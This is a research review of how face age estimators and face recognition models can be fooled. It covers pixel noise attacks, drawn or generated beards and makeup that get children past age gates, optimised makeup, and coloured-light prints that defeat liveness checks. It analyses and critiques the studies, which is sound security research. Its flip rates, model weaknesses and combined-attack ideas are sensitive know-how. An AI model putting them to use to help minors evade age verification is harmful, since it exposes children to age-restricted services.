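At a noise level of 4/256, VGG16-Face misclassified at least 79% of the photos it had first classified correctly, and ResNet50-Face at least 63%. The median photo therefore needed a change of less than about four brightness levels to be misclassified. In the 2020 RobFR benchmark, single-step dodging attacks on ArcFace needed a median change of 1.97 levels. These figures don't show whether age estimators or face recognition models are weaker, because a wrong age group is a different error from a missed match and Liao tested nothing below 4/256.

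The age groups also don't fit an age gate at 18, since one runs from 15 to 20. At 16/256, VGG16-Face placed 86% of the altered photos at least two groups from the correct one, and ResNet50-Face placed 74% that far off, but these shares combine overestimates and underestimates. At 32/256 and above, some of the altered faces also looked older or younger to human viewers.

In 2019 Matak attacked models that predict an exact year of age. He trained two network designs, each with two training algorithms (SGD and Adam), and altered 100 test photos. His FGSM attack changed pixel values by up to 5 levels out of 255 and used the target ages of 90 and 10 mentioned earlier. He also tried Carlini and Wagner's attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. The table gives the mean absolute error in years.

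| Model | Original photos | After FGSM | After Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGD | 6.69 | 32.25 | 29.35 |
| ResNet-50, Adam | 9.50 | 47.79 | 9.50 |
| InceptionResNetV2, SGD | 5.40 | 19.32 | 7.51 |
| InceptionResNetV2, Adam | 4.62 | 15.03 | 6.79 |

Matak describes the largest increase in error, from 9.50 to 47.79 years, as an average shift of 38 years. The average shift was at least that large, and could be larger if some estimates erred in the opposite direction before the attack. For the same model, he shows three photos altered by one brightness level per pixel value, whose estimates moved from 28 to 59, from 59 to 28 and from 28 to 64. Three chosen examples don't give a success rate, but they show that very faint noise can move an estimate by more than 30 years.

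The Carlini–Wagner results probably reflect poor attack settings more than robust models. The attack found no adversarial examples for the model that FGSM fooled most, even after 100,000 iterations. On the other ResNet-50, it made larger changes on average than FGSM, although it is designed to find the smallest change that works.

Matak also asks whether bigger networks resist noise better, because the InceptionResNetV2 models have about twice as many parameters and their errors rose less. Four models are too few to tell, since the two designs also take images of different sizes, and changing only the training algorithm moved the increase in ResNet-50's error from 25.6 to 38.3 years.

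### Noise built on another model

Liao's tests show that transfer between age classifiers varies widely. With a noise budget of 16/256, noise built on ResNet50-Face lowered the accuracy of VGG16-Face from 56.7% to 35.4%, while noise built on VGG16-Face itself lowered it to 4.3%. Both tests used the same dataset and budget, so the difference is a fair measure of how much the attacker lost by using another model. On a third network, InceptionV3, accuracy was 14.5% with noise from VGG16-Face and 23.0% with noise from ResNet50-Face. Many of those errors were small, however. With noise from VGG16-Face, InceptionV3 still put 45% of photos in the right age group or an adjacent one.

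Matak had far less success than Liao. He trained substitute networks on 778 photos labelled by the target model, and the best transferred attack raised a target's error from 6.99 to 10.66 years. His semi-targeted attack, which used four broad age bands, raised a target's error by at most 2.5 years. The difference in results may come from the training data, since Liao's networks were all trained on the same dataset.

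Even Matak's small effects may not be true transfer. In one test, the altered photos lowered the substitute's error from 10.7 to 7.0 years but raised the target's by 2.8 years. Any noise might raise that target's error, but he did not test random noise. He also uploaded several altered photos to Microsoft's age-guessing website, where most failed but an occasional one worked.

His other black-box method, the boundary attack, succeeded on every photo he tried. He reports about 16,000 queries per photo in his summary, but 77,000 for the finished image in the caption of his worked example.

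### Hiding several traits at once

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible-Face*, built the most elaborate attack on age estimates so far. To protect privacy, the attack alters a photo before someone posts it, so that software misreads the person's gender, age and race. A wrong age counts as a success whether it is too high or too low.

The tool first looks for one rectangle of the face that carries most of the information about all three traits. It hides the rest of the photo and computes a score:

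score = (θₘ / K) Σₖ D(Mₖ(x_M), Mₖ(x)) + θₛ · area

Here x is the photo, x_M is the same photo with only the rectangle visible, and K is the number of traits. Mₖ gives the model's predicted probabilities for trait k, D measures how much those probabilities differ between the two photos, and the two θ values are weights. A low score means the model makes almost the same predictions from a small rectangle as from the whole face.

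The search starts with a large rectangle centred on a point near the eyes, nose or mouth, then moves its corners inward from one facial landmark to the next. It uses simulated annealing, which accepts every improvement and accepts a worse rectangle with probability e^(−δ/T), where δ is the increase in the score and T falls by 5% at each step, from 10 to 0.1. Accepting some worse rectangles early helps the search avoid settling on a poor solution.

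A generator network then turns the contents of the rectangle into noise, limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The generator learns to make the model misread every trait while keeping the noise small and the photo natural-looking. It also learns to make the noise work even after another network tries to remove it.

To help the noise transfer, the tool adds a small push based on gradients. For each trait, it computes the gradient at the photo and corrects it with the gradients at ten slightly noisy copies, x₁ to x₁₀:

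∇J(x) − [∇J(x) − (1/10) Σᵢ ∇J(xᵢ)] = (1/10) Σᵢ ∇J(xᵢ)

Yang, Li and colleagues call this variance reduction. The first two terms cancel, leaving only the average gradient over the ten copies. The tool rescales that average so that no single trait dominates, adds the traits' uncorrected gradients and keeps only the signs. Averaging should help because it removes quirks of the gradient at a single point, which another model is unlikely to share.

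### What the results imply for age

The study has no separate success rate for age. It counts a photo as a success only if the model gets every trait wrong at once:

joint success = (photos with gender, age and race all wrong) / (all photos)

Every joint success includes a wrong age, so the joint rate is a lower limit on the share of photos with a wrong age. Eight tools designed to hide identity had joint success rates below 3%, but they could have changed the age estimate in many more photos. The joint rate also includes photos for which the model's estimate was already wrong before they were altered.

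For the white-box tests, Yang, Li and colleagues trained six networks and divided age into 20-year bands. They describe joint success as consistently high across all six. They also tested celebrity photos labelled with ten traits, including "young". Joint success stayed above 86%, so the model got the "young" label wrong at least that often. But because the label is yes-or-no, anyone who knew the photos had been altered could reverse the model's answer and be right just as often.

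In the most quoted result, the researchers built noise on one of the six networks and tested it on the other five. Joint success fell by 17.2% on average for Invisible-Face, and by 50% or more for the other noise methods. The 17.2% is the loss from moving to a different network, not the share of photos on which the noise failed.

The joint measure also overstates the loss for any single trait. Suppose a model misreads each of three traits in 98% of photos, independently of one another. Joint success is then 94%. If each rate falls to 80% on another model, joint success falls to 51%, a drop of 43 points compared with 18 for each trait. The other methods may therefore have transferred better on age alone than their joint results suggest. However, three of the six networks were ResNets of different depths, which probably made transfer easier than it would be for an outsider attacking an unfamiliar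 design.

The commercial tests covered Baidu Brain, Tencent Cloud, Aliyun and Face++, and replaced race with facial expression. The researchers report that Invisible-Face had only moderate joint success on these services, though more than the other noise methods. An image generator that redraws the face did better than Invisible-Face, while FGSM and PGD did much worse.

A combined score gives a rough idea of the success rate on these services. It is the harmonic mean of joint success M and image quality Q, which lies between 0 and 1:

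H = 2 / (1/M + 1/Q)

Invisible-Face had an H score between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the service. Since Q can't exceed 1, M must be at least H / (2 − H), which ranges from 42% to 49% across the services. Each service therefore got the age wrong in at least 42% of the altered photos. Some of those errors would have occurred without the noise, so the figure doesn't isolate the attack's effect.

### Image quality and identity

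In Yang, Li and colleagues' image-quality tests, Invisible-Face scored about 24% higher on SSIM and 25% higher on PSNR than the average of the other methods. Part of that advantage comes from its smaller noise budget. FGSM, PGD and three related attacks had an average PSNR of about 27.3 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 11 levels, whereas noise limited to 8 levels can't lower PSNR below 30.1 dB. The unequal budgets strengthen the transfer result, because at least some of the methods that transferred worse used stronger noise.

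The researchers also asked 30 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 10, how much of the original information and natural look each image kept. Invisible-Face had the best overall ratings. But the volunteers did not judge whether two photos showed the same person, and the researchers did not run a face recognition model on the altered images. The results therefore don't show whether someone could fool an age check this way and still match their photo on file.

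### A watermark that tries to keep the match

FAIC-Attack, by Zheng and colleagues, places a visible watermark on the photo and searches for the position, size, transparency and rotation that mislead an age estimator. The search also tries to keep the face's identity unchanged. It treats the model as a black box and uses an algorithm called DDE, presumably a form of differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and tests candidate settings without needing gradients.

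The watermark is visible, but it is still an optimised perturbation. The attacker adjusts only a handful of numbers instead of changing each pixel value separately, though the mark may alert a person who reviews the photo.

According to the abstract, the method keeps identity more stable during the attack, and varying the watermark's size and rotation improves success. The abstract gives no success rate, similarity score or match threshold, so it supports the idea of a joint attack but doesn't show how often one works.

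### Differences between groups

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, tested whether some groups of people are easier to attack than others. They trained networks on face datasets including UTKFace and Adience, then used two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, to estimate how far each photo was from a change of label. For a group P and a distance r, they computed

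share still safe = (photos in P classified correctly and further than r from a change) / (all photos in P)

In almost all cases, some subgroups were less robust than others, sometimes along lines of race or gender. In one example from an age classifier, a perturbation of length 0.5 changed the label for a Black woman's photo, but one of the same size did not change the label for a white man's. Such a gap can exist even when accuracy on clean photos is equal, because one group's photos may lie closer to the decision boundary.

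However, the measure partly reflects accuracy rather than robustness. At r = 0, it is the share of the group that the model classifies correctly. If a model classifies 90% of one group and 60% of another correctly, and the same noise flips half of the correct answers in each, the safe shares are 45% and 30%. The second group looks less robust, although the noise worked equally well on both. A fairer comparison would count only photos that the model classified correctly before the noise was added.

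The direction of the error also matters for an age gate, but the distances combine both directions. The gate would wrongly admit more minors from a group whose estimates rise easily and refuse more adults from a group whose estimates fall easily.

### Untested models and budgets

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers. The main test of a regression model is in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, which attacked a ResNeXt50 network with FGSM, PGD and two other methods on 1,200 photos. Its detector caught the altered images with at least 96% accuracy when it wrongly rejected 1% of clean ones, but the paper does not report how often the attacks moved an estimate by the required four years.

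No published test seems to measure how FGSM or PGD affects models that report an expected age, such as DEX, or ordinal models. In an ordinal design such as OR-CNN, which Paplhám and Franc describe, an attacker might have to flip three yes-or-no answers to move an estimate from 15 to 18. It is an open question whether that takes more noise than shifting an expected age. MiVOLO and the vision-language models, which are among the most accurate age estimators, also seem to lack white-box tests of this kind.

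Age estimators have also had little testing at small perturbation budgets. Liao's smallest budget was 4/256, Matak measured average errors only at 5/255, and Invisible-Face used 8/255. The RobFR benchmark found that most recognition models already fail below four levels, but the only evidence on age estimation in that range is Matak's three photos at one level. A useful next test would be to run PGD at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels on photos of minors and report the flip rate for each year of age.

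## What do makeup, drawn beards and accessories do to each?

Two studies from 2026 found that appearance changes such as a drawn beard or ordinary makeup often get minors past an age gate, at least in edited photos. In face recognition, real beards and everyday makeup lower the similarity between two photos of the same person, but they seem to cause few failed matches when the photos are good. Makeup optimised against a recognition model is far more damaging. In one physical test, it cut recognition from 48% of video frames to 1%.

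None of these studies tested the same beard or makeup on both an age estimator and a recognition model, so like-for-like comparisons are possible only within a single study.

### Drawn marks on children's faces

Sarridis and colleagues (July 2026) drew four kinds of mark on photos of children whom an age gate set at 13 should refuse. They tested seven models on three datasets. Three are ordinary image networks (FairFace, MiVOLO and ViT-Age), and two are vision-language models fine-tuned to classify photos by age group (SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2). The other two, Qwen2.5-VL from 2025 and LLaVA-1.6 from January 2024, are general models prompted with a written question about the photo. One of the datasets is also called FairFace.

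The table gives the average flip rate over all 21 combinations of model and dataset, the range across them, and the average change in estimated age. The last two columns show the results of repeating the test with photorealistic edits from an image generator.

| Change | Flip rate, drawn | Range | Age shift, drawn | Flip rate, photorealistic | Age shift, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
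| Beard stubble | 20.8% | 0.2–61.4% | +2.9 years | 36.3% | +6.5 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 0.1–39.5% | +1.6 years | 8.8% | +1.3 years |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 0.1–22.4% | −0.2 years | 9.8% | +0.8 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 0–8.4% | +0.1 years | 15.7% | +2.3 years |

The effect depends at least as much on the model as on the mark. Drawn stubble flipped between 42.5% and 61.4% of MiVOLO's correct refusals, depending on the dataset, but at most 7.3% of LLaVA-1.6's. The 61.4% figure is for children aged 3 to 9, all at least three years below the threshold. SigLIP2 was unusually sensitive to lipstick, with flip rates of 17.8% to 39.5%.

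Accuracy on unaltered photos is a poor guide to these differences. On the UTKFace dataset, FairFace, ViT-Age, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 all had average errors between 3.0 and 3.3 years, but their flip rates with stubble were 19.0%, 37.3%, 16.5% and 7.3%, respectively. The size of the age shift doesn't fully explain the differences either. Stubble raised LLaVA-1.6's estimates by 1.5 years and FairFace's by 1.8, but FairFace's flip rate was more than twice as high. Before stubble was added, LLaVA-1.6 refused 98.0% of these children and FairFace refused 83.7%, so LLaVA-1.6's estimates probably started further below 13.

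Only stubble and lipstick led to many more children being admitted overall. Stubble reduced the average share of children refused from 87.9% to 71.2%, and lipstick reduced it to 80.7%. Eye makeup lowered it by 1.1 percentage points and a drawn moustache by 0.1, because nearly as many children were newly refused as were newly admitted.

The photorealistic edits had a larger effect than the drawn ones for everything except lipstick. The flip rate rose from 20.8% to 36.3% for the beard, the largest increase in percentage points, and from 2.5% to 15.7% for the moustache, the largest proportional increase. Realism may not be the only reason, since a generated beard can be fuller than drawn stubble and an image generator also redraws the surrounding skin.

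Vulnerability also differed between groups of children. On the FairFace dataset, the average flip rate with stubble added was 24.0% for Indian children, 23.7% for Black children, 17.7% for white children and 13.9% for East Asian children. White children had slightly higher rates than Indian children for lipstick and moustaches, so Sarridis and colleagues are not quite right to describe the rates for Indian, Black and Middle Eastern children as consistently higher than for other groups.

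Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four marks. The gap was clearest for eye makeup (4.8% against 2.4%) and lipstick (10.2% against 7.8%), and smaller for stubble (19.2% against 17.9%). The study gives no confidence intervals for these groups.

### Generated beards, grey hair and wrinkles

Shen and colleagues (February 2026) tested older subjects against a higher threshold of 18. They used an image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to add a beard, grey hair, makeup or wrinkles to 329 photos of people aged 10 to 21, then measured the attack conversion rate (ACR) of eight models. Five were specialised age estimators, and three were vision-language models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5-Nano. Newer versions may behave differently.

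| Change | Average ACR | Range across models | Average age shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 47% | 28–69% | +3.6 years |
| Makeup | 37% | 29–49% | about 0 |
| Wrinkles | 27% | 19–34% | +1.5 years |
| Grey hair | 23% | 13–33% | +2.1 years |
| All four | 69% | 59–83% | +7.7 years |

In one example, a beard raised MiVOLO's estimate for a 12-year-old from 13 to 33. Most cases were less extreme. Estimates for people aged 15 to 17 were the most likely to cross the threshold, because they were already close to 18. Single changes rarely pushed estimates for those aged 10 to 12 over it.

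Shen and colleagues combined the changes by blending the four edited photos instead of running the generator four times. Where edits overlapped, the beard took priority. The four separate shifts add up to about 7.2 years, close to the combined shift of 7.7, so on average the effects roughly add. Individual models differed considerably from this average. GPT-5-Nano's combined shift was about three-quarters of the sum of its separate shifts, while the combined shift for Herosan, a specialised model, was twice the sum of its separate shifts.

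The combined ACRs are based on small samples. Only 286 combined photos were usable, and each model had first classed between 41 and 92 of those people as minors. GPT-5-Nano's rate of 59.4% has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 71%. Five of the nine authors, including the corresponding author, are affiliated with a company, Reality Inc., and one of the tested models, Custom-Best, comes from the group's earlier benchmark. The results were not favorable to Custom-Best, which had a combined ACR of 75.3%.

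The vision-language models had lower combined ACRs (59% to 71%) than the specialised ones (63% to 83%), but the ranges overlap and Shen and colleagues ran no significance test. The paper's results table implies that 146 of 229 "minor" predictions flipped for the vision-language models, or 64%, but one of its charts gives 146 of 209, or 70%. The specialised models' rate was 72%, so the gap is eight points by the table or two by the chart.

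The specialised models and the vision-language models differ more clearly when each change is applied separately. A beard had an ACR of 47% to 69% on the specialised models and 28% to 37% on the vision-language models. Grey hair affected the vision-language models more, shifting their age estimates by 3.0 to 5.2 years, compared with 0.3 to 1.4 years for the specialised models. The two kinds of model therefore seem to rely on different cues, and which one looks more robust depends on the disguise.

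Shen and colleagues say their edits simulate what a teenager could do in under ten minutes with drugstore cosmetics. That is doubtful for the beard, because they instructed the generator to make it realistic and full, with some grey. A costume beard would look worse on camera, and a person reviewing the photo would probably question any full beard on a 12-year-old. Sarridis and colleagues' drawn marks are closer to what a child could manage.

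Neither study tested physical makeup or false beards on people. Shen and colleagues chose simulation to avoid experiments on minors, and they note that lighting, camera angle and skin type could change the result. The two papers cite little physical evidence. Sarridis and colleagues point to a 2026 WIRED story about a child who fooled an online age check with a fake moustache. Shen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Chen, Dantcheva and Ross, which included real makeup and found that it could raise the average error of age estimates by up to 5.84 years, though average error doesn't show whether the estimates rose or fell.

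### A real sign of age that is easy to fake

Sarridis and colleagues distinguish spurious cues from those that come with physical maturity. Makeup is a spurious cue because it is associated with adulthood in the training photos but isn't a consequence of ageing. Facial hair and wrinkles do come with physical maturity, so a model that gives weight to a beard is using valid evidence, which improves its estimates on photos of undisguised faces.

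The evidence loses its value once people start to fake it. Let a be the share of adults among the people who use an age gate, and let b₁ and b₂ be the shares of adults and minors who appear to have beards. The chance that a bearded face belongs to an adult is

P(adult | beard) = a·b₁ / (a·b₁ + (1 − a)·b₂)

In an invented example, half the users are adults, and 25% of adults and 0.5% of minors have beards, so 98% of bearded users are adults. If one in five of the beardless minors draws on a beard that the model can't tell from a real one, only 55% of the users who appear bearded are adults. A test set without drawn-on beards would not reveal the problem.

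Sensitivity to drawn beards differs from sensitivity to invisible noise. Noise built on one model often works poorly on another, whereas drawn stubble raised the average estimate in all 21 combinations that Sarridis and colleagues tested. A person can also see the beard and may use it to judge age. A model that ignored beards completely would lose information that helps identify grown men.

The drawn moustache gives some further evidence that the models respond to beards in particular. If any dark mark on the face raised age estimates, the moustache should have raised them as well, but its average effect was close to zero. The comparison is imperfect because stubble covers more of the face.

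The models' use of valid age cues doesn't fully explain their errors, because one cue also outweighed all the others in their estimates. In one of Sarridis and colleagues' examples, drawn stubble made four of the seven models estimate a 6-year-old's age as 13 or over, and red lipstick did the same to five, even though everything else about the face showed a young child. The models also reacted to stubble on girls at least as strongly as on boys, although a beard on a girl should be a sign that it's fake.

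Sarridis and colleagues lowered the flip rates by training a small classifier on the networks' internal features, without changing the networks. The networks apparently already contained the information needed to avoid the mistake.

Neither cosmetic study included optimised noise, so it remains unknown whether the models that resist drawn beards also tend to resist noise.

### Ordinary beards and makeup in face recognition

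Using a beard as a cue makes an age estimator more accurate, but a recognition model is trained to represent photos of the same man similarly whether or not he has shaved. It is therefore reasonable to expect recognition models to largely ignore beards, and the evidence partly supports this.

*Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) studied real beards in police mugshots of about 17,700 men. It measured how much of each image was facial hair, then used two recognition models, ArcFace and AdaFace, to compare photos. Among white men, two photos of the same man had an average similarity of 0.67 when he was clean-shaven in one and had a large beard in the other, and 0.74 when he had a large beard in both.

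A drop of that size would rarely stop two photos of the same person from matching. Across all pairs, the rates of false matches and false non-matches were equal, at about 1 in 20,000. Those pairs include men whose beards hadn't changed, so the failure rate for men who had grown or shaved one is probably higher. Ozturk and colleagues say they would need more same-person pairs to measure such low rates accurately.

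The effect on comparisons between strangers was much larger in relative terms. Ozturk and colleagues set a threshold for each racial group that gave one false match in 10,000 comparisons overall.

| Two different men | False matches per 10,000, white men | False matches per 10,000, Black men |
|---|---|---|
| One clean-shaven, one with a large beard | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Both with large beards | 9.47 | 4.23 |

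Recognition models were 24 times as likely to match two different white people when both had beards as when their facial hair differed, and 13 times as likely for two different Black people. The models therefore partly treat a similar beard as a sign of the same person. Even so, they matched fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people with beards, far below the rate at which beards fooled age estimators.

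*Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduces Hadrian, a harder test built from the same kind of photo. Every same-person pair shows one clean-shaven and one fully bearded face, and every different-person pair shows two full beards, so facial hair suggests the wrong answer in every pair. Fifteen recognition models averaged 1.42% lower accuracy on Hadrian than on CPLFW, a well-known test built around changes in head pose.

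Hadrian is a stress test and doesn't estimate how often a man who grows a beard would fail a check. Its difficulty depends heavily on which image pairs it includes. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy was below 55%, where guessing would score 50%, until they limited how often a single image could appear.

*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) also found that average similarity was lower between a clean-shaven and a bearded image than between two images with similar facial hair. In *CounterFace* (2024), Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues used image generators to add or remove 20 features on synthetic faces and tested six recognition systems, two of them commercial. Features that cover part of the face, including facial hair and face masks, lowered the performance of all six systems.

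Evidence on ordinary makeup comes mainly from comparisons between men and women. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) removed photos where software detected makeup. Among the remaining women, similarity scores between photos of the same person were higher, which fits the idea that makeup makes such photos less alike. But scores between different women also rose, contrary to what the researchers expected. Removing photos changes which women are in the sample, so makeup may not be the only cause.

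*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) balanced the photos so that men and women had equal numbers with makeup. Women's false non-match rates fell on both datasets. On a set of Asian celebrities, women still did worse than men, but by a smaller margin.

These shifts in face recognition error rates or similarity scores are small, whereas age estimators' decisions often changed in the two cosmetic studies. This suggests that ordinary appearance changes harm age checks more than identity checks. However, the studies aren't directly comparable, because the recognition studies used adults, mostly with real beards and makeup, while the age studies used edited photos of young people, many of whom were already close to the age threshold.

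### Makeup optimised against recognition

*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative physical test because the same people, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28, wore both random and optimised makeup.

The method uses the gradients of one recognition model, FaceNet, to find the part of the face that matters most for identifying the person. A researcher then adds digital makeup there, such as eyeshadow, blush or contouring, in everyday colours. The process repeats until FaceNet no longer recognises the photo. A makeup artist copies the result onto the person's face, and the person walks past two cameras linked to a different model, ArcFace.

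| Condition | Frames in which ArcFace recognised the person |
|---|---|
| No makeup | 47.57% |
| Random makeup | 33.73% |
| Optimised makeup | 1.22% |

In the digital versions, the random makeup was on average slightly more intense than the optimised makeup, so the amount of makeup doesn't explain the difference. Its placement and colour must have mattered. The optimised makeup also worked on a model other than the one used to design it.

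The effect of random makeup is less certain. One woman's recognition rate fell from 34.7% of frames to 4.4%, while one man's fell only from 66.2% to 65.0%, and the rate rose for at least two people. Each person walked down the corridor only once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to differences between walks.

A corridor camera is a harder setting than a selfie check, as the 47.57% baseline shows. On frontal digital photos, ArcFace recognised all 20 people with random makeup and none with optimised makeup. This result is better evidence about selfies, but with only 20 people, random makeup could still make up to about 14% of matches fail without any failures appearing in the sample.

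Random makeup seemed harmless in the edited photos but lowered recognition by nearly 14 points in the corridor video. The effect of physical makeup on age estimates could differ just as much from the simulated effect, in either direction.

### Glasses, hats and coloured light

Most physical attacks on recognition use accessories that carry an optimised pattern, like the eyeglass frames and hat described earlier. The frames could be used for both dodging and impersonation, and the hat pattern, AdvHat, targeted ArcFace under real camera conditions. Yin and colleagues stuck an eye-shadow patch on a person's face. Guetta and colleagues argue that all of these are conspicuous, and that many identity checks require people to remove glasses and hats.

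Neither age study tests a direct equivalent of these attacks. Results for a printed pattern designed to change an embedding aren't evidence of what ordinary glasses would do to an age estimate. Shen and colleagues list hats and glasses among the changes they haven't tested.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, attacked a different part of the system, presentation attack detection (PAD). Many services run this software before comparing identities to try to tell a live face from a photo, screen or mask. Their method, AdvColor, shows the camera a printed photo of the target under coloured light. A search algorithm finds the colour by testing filters on a digital copy until the PAD model accepts the photo as a live face.

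In the physical test, prints fooled the PAD model 7% of the time under normal light and more than 96% of the time under the chosen colours, with a reported success rate of 88% against the whole system. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38, but in the digital tests the search took an average of 24,315 queries for a version designed to withstand changes in lighting and camera angle.

The 88% may overstate the overall result. Cao and colleagues define that measure as the share of photos that match the right person, out of those that passed PAD and an image-quality check. If the physical figure follows this definition, at most about 84% of the prints passed every stage.

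AdvColor makes a system treat a printed photo of the target as a live person. The recognition model still identifies the face correctly, because the print shows the target. An age gate that depends on PAD could fail in the same way with a printed photo of an adult, even if its age estimator were perfect. AdvColor's success rate is therefore useful for comparing complete systems, but it provides little evidence about whether age estimation or recognition is easier to fool.

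### Passing the age check and the face match together

Neither Sarridis and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues ran a recognition model on their edited photos, so nobody knows how many of the minors who passed the age gate would also have matched a photo on file. The two editing methods probably affect identity differently, because a drawn overlay changes only the pixels it covers, while an image generator regenerates the whole photo and may make unrequested changes to the face.

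*MakeupMirror* (2026) describes a method for copying makeup from one photo to another. Its edited faces scored about 60% higher on FaceNet similarity to the original faces than those from an earlier method, Stable-Makeup, although both methods reproduced the reference makeup about equally well in the eye and mouth regions. A failed match after a makeup edit could therefore be caused by the editing method, and wouldn't show that a person wearing the same makeup would fail the check.

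Screening the edits makes human judgement less of an obstacle. Ramesh and colleagues used automatic checks to reject poor edits, then asked 900 people about a sample of the remaining pairs. Respondents judged that identity was preserved in 96.9% of the 1,583 pairs surveyed. That figure covers many kinds of change, not just beards and makeup, and it doesn't apply to Shen and colleagues' photos, which went through less demanding checks.

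The mugshot results suggest that a beard alone would usually not prevent a match. If 95% of the photos with drawn stubble still matched (a figure invented for illustration), between 15.8% and 20.8% of the children whom the average age gate had correctly refused would pass both checks. The true share could be lower for the generated edits, which changed estimated age more but may also have changed the face.

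## Does a perturbation that fools one model fool the other?

Noise optimised against only one kind of model probably has little effect on the other, but an attacker who optimises against both could probably fool both with one image. The evidence is indirect, because no published experiment seems to compare attacks on an age estimator and a face recognition model under matched conditions, or to measure how noise optimised for one affects the other.

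Accidental transfer and joint optimisation need separate evidence. In accidental transfer, an attack on one model also happens to fool the other. In joint optimisation, the attack's objective includes both models, as in the attacks described earlier that change an attribute while preserving the match.

### The nearest experiment

Li, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Sibling-Attack*, used facial attributes to improve impersonation attacks on face recognition. Their network has a shared core that splits into a recognition branch and an attribute branch. They altered one person's photo to minimise

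λ₁(1 − cos_R) + λ₂(1 − cos_A)

where cos_R and cos_A are the similarities between the altered photo and the target's photo in the recognition and attribute branches, and the λ values are weights. They allowed changes of up to 40/255, five times the 8/255 common in other studies, so the noise is visible.

On 1,000 pairs of photos from the LFW dataset, the attack succeeded against the commercial service Face++ in 96.1% of attempts. Noise built on two recognition models with ordinary PGD succeeded in 46.7% or 60.4%, depending on which two models were used. Averaging the recognition and attribute losses gave 69.8%. Sharing one core network raised that to 77.4%, and alternating between the branches raised it to 95.5%. Li and colleagues don't report testing the alternating method on a pair of recognition models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on Face++ comes from the attribute information.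 That information does seem to help, though. With a shared core but no alternation, the attack succeeded in 97% to 98% of attempts on two other recognition models, compared with 76% to 78% when both branches did recognition.

They also tested the images on an attribute model that the attack had not used. The total change in its scores was 6% to 9% larger than with noise built on an attribute model alone. If those scores run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the total change was only about 0.15 to 0.24 per photo, summed over a whole group of attributes. The results do not show age separately, and they did not test noise built on a recognition model alone. The experiment suggests that the two tasks share some weaknesses, but it does not show how often a dodging attack would also change an age estimate.

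### How much identity is in an age estimator?

One approach is to ask whether the two kinds of model extract similar information from a face. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data*, tested how well 14 models' internal features identify people. The purpose was legal, because European data protection law defines biometric data partly by whether they can be used to identify someone. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which makes two of the tested models and would presumably benefit from a finding that age estimators fall outside that definition.

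Marshalkin averaged each layer's output over the image, treated the result as an embedding and compared pairs of photos by cosine similarity. Marshalkin also froze each model and trained an added module, called a probe, to extract identity from the model's final features. The training used photos labelled by person and ArcFace's loss.

The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each model missed at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, before and after adding the probe. AgeDB-30 compares photos of the same person taken about 30 years apart, and CFP-FP compares frontal photos with profiles. The "before" figures come from each model's best layer.

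| Model | Trained for | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Recognition | 0.23% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Sumsub age estimator | Age | 27% → 2% | 97% → 67% | 80% → 28% |
| FairFace | Age, gender, race | 57% → 20% | 98% → 97% | 82% → 74% |
| Age+gender ViT | Age, gender | 67% → 10% | 98% → 92% | 89% → 54% |
| InsightFace age+gender | Age, gender | 68% → 60% | 99% → 99% | 95% → 96% |
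| FaceLib | Age, gender | 71% → 35% | 97% → 98% | 95% → 94% |
| Age estimation PyTorch | Age | 95% → 77% | 98% → 98% | 98% → 96% |
| SSR-Net | Age | 95% → 81% | 98% → 98% | 97% → 96% |
| Perception Encoder | General vision | 21% → 3% | 98% → 73% | 80% → 33% |
| DINOv3 | General vision | 37% → 3% | 96% → 68% | 81% → 36% |
| ImageNet classifier | General vision | 76% → 9% | 98% → 88% | 96% → 56% |
| Sumsub sex estimator | Sex | 76% → 29% | 96% → 97% | 96% → 87% |
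| Spoofing detector | PAD | 85% → 61% | 98% → 98% | 98% → 96% |
| DeepFace emotion | Emotion | 88% → 88% | 96% → 98% | 98% → 98% |

None of the age estimators would be usable for face verification, but the Sumsub one did much better than chance on LFW. At an FMR of 1%, it missed 27% of same-person pairs, whereas guessing would miss 99%. Marshalkin's conclusion that all the age estimators perform at or near chance is therefore too strong for LFW.

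In the layer analysis, every age estimator missed about 95% of same-person pairs in its early layers. That rate fell in the later layers of the Sumsub model and FairFace but stayed above 90% throughout SSR-Net and Age estimation PyTorch.

Marshalkin also argues from the AgeDB-30 results that features suited to age are orthogonal to those that identify people. But the general vision models did just as badly on that test without any training on age, so the result doesn't show that learning age removes identity information.

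The probe recovered a lot of identity information that simple averaging had missed. It reduced the Sumsub age estimator's error on LFW to 2%, which is still about nine times ArcFace's. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the probed model missed 17% of same-person pairs on LFW, 91% on AgeDB-30 and 68% on CFP-FP. Marshalkin points out that a model with a probe is a new recognition system, not the original age estimator. That matters for the legal argument, but the result still suggests that some age estimators respond to details that distinguish one person from another, which is relevant to transfer.

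### How much age is in an identity embedding?

There is less evidence on the reverse question. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Diniz and Schwartz, who found that a recognition model's hidden layers can predict facial attributes. This finding supports the idea of shared information, but it doesn't show how many years off an age estimate from an identity embedding would be.

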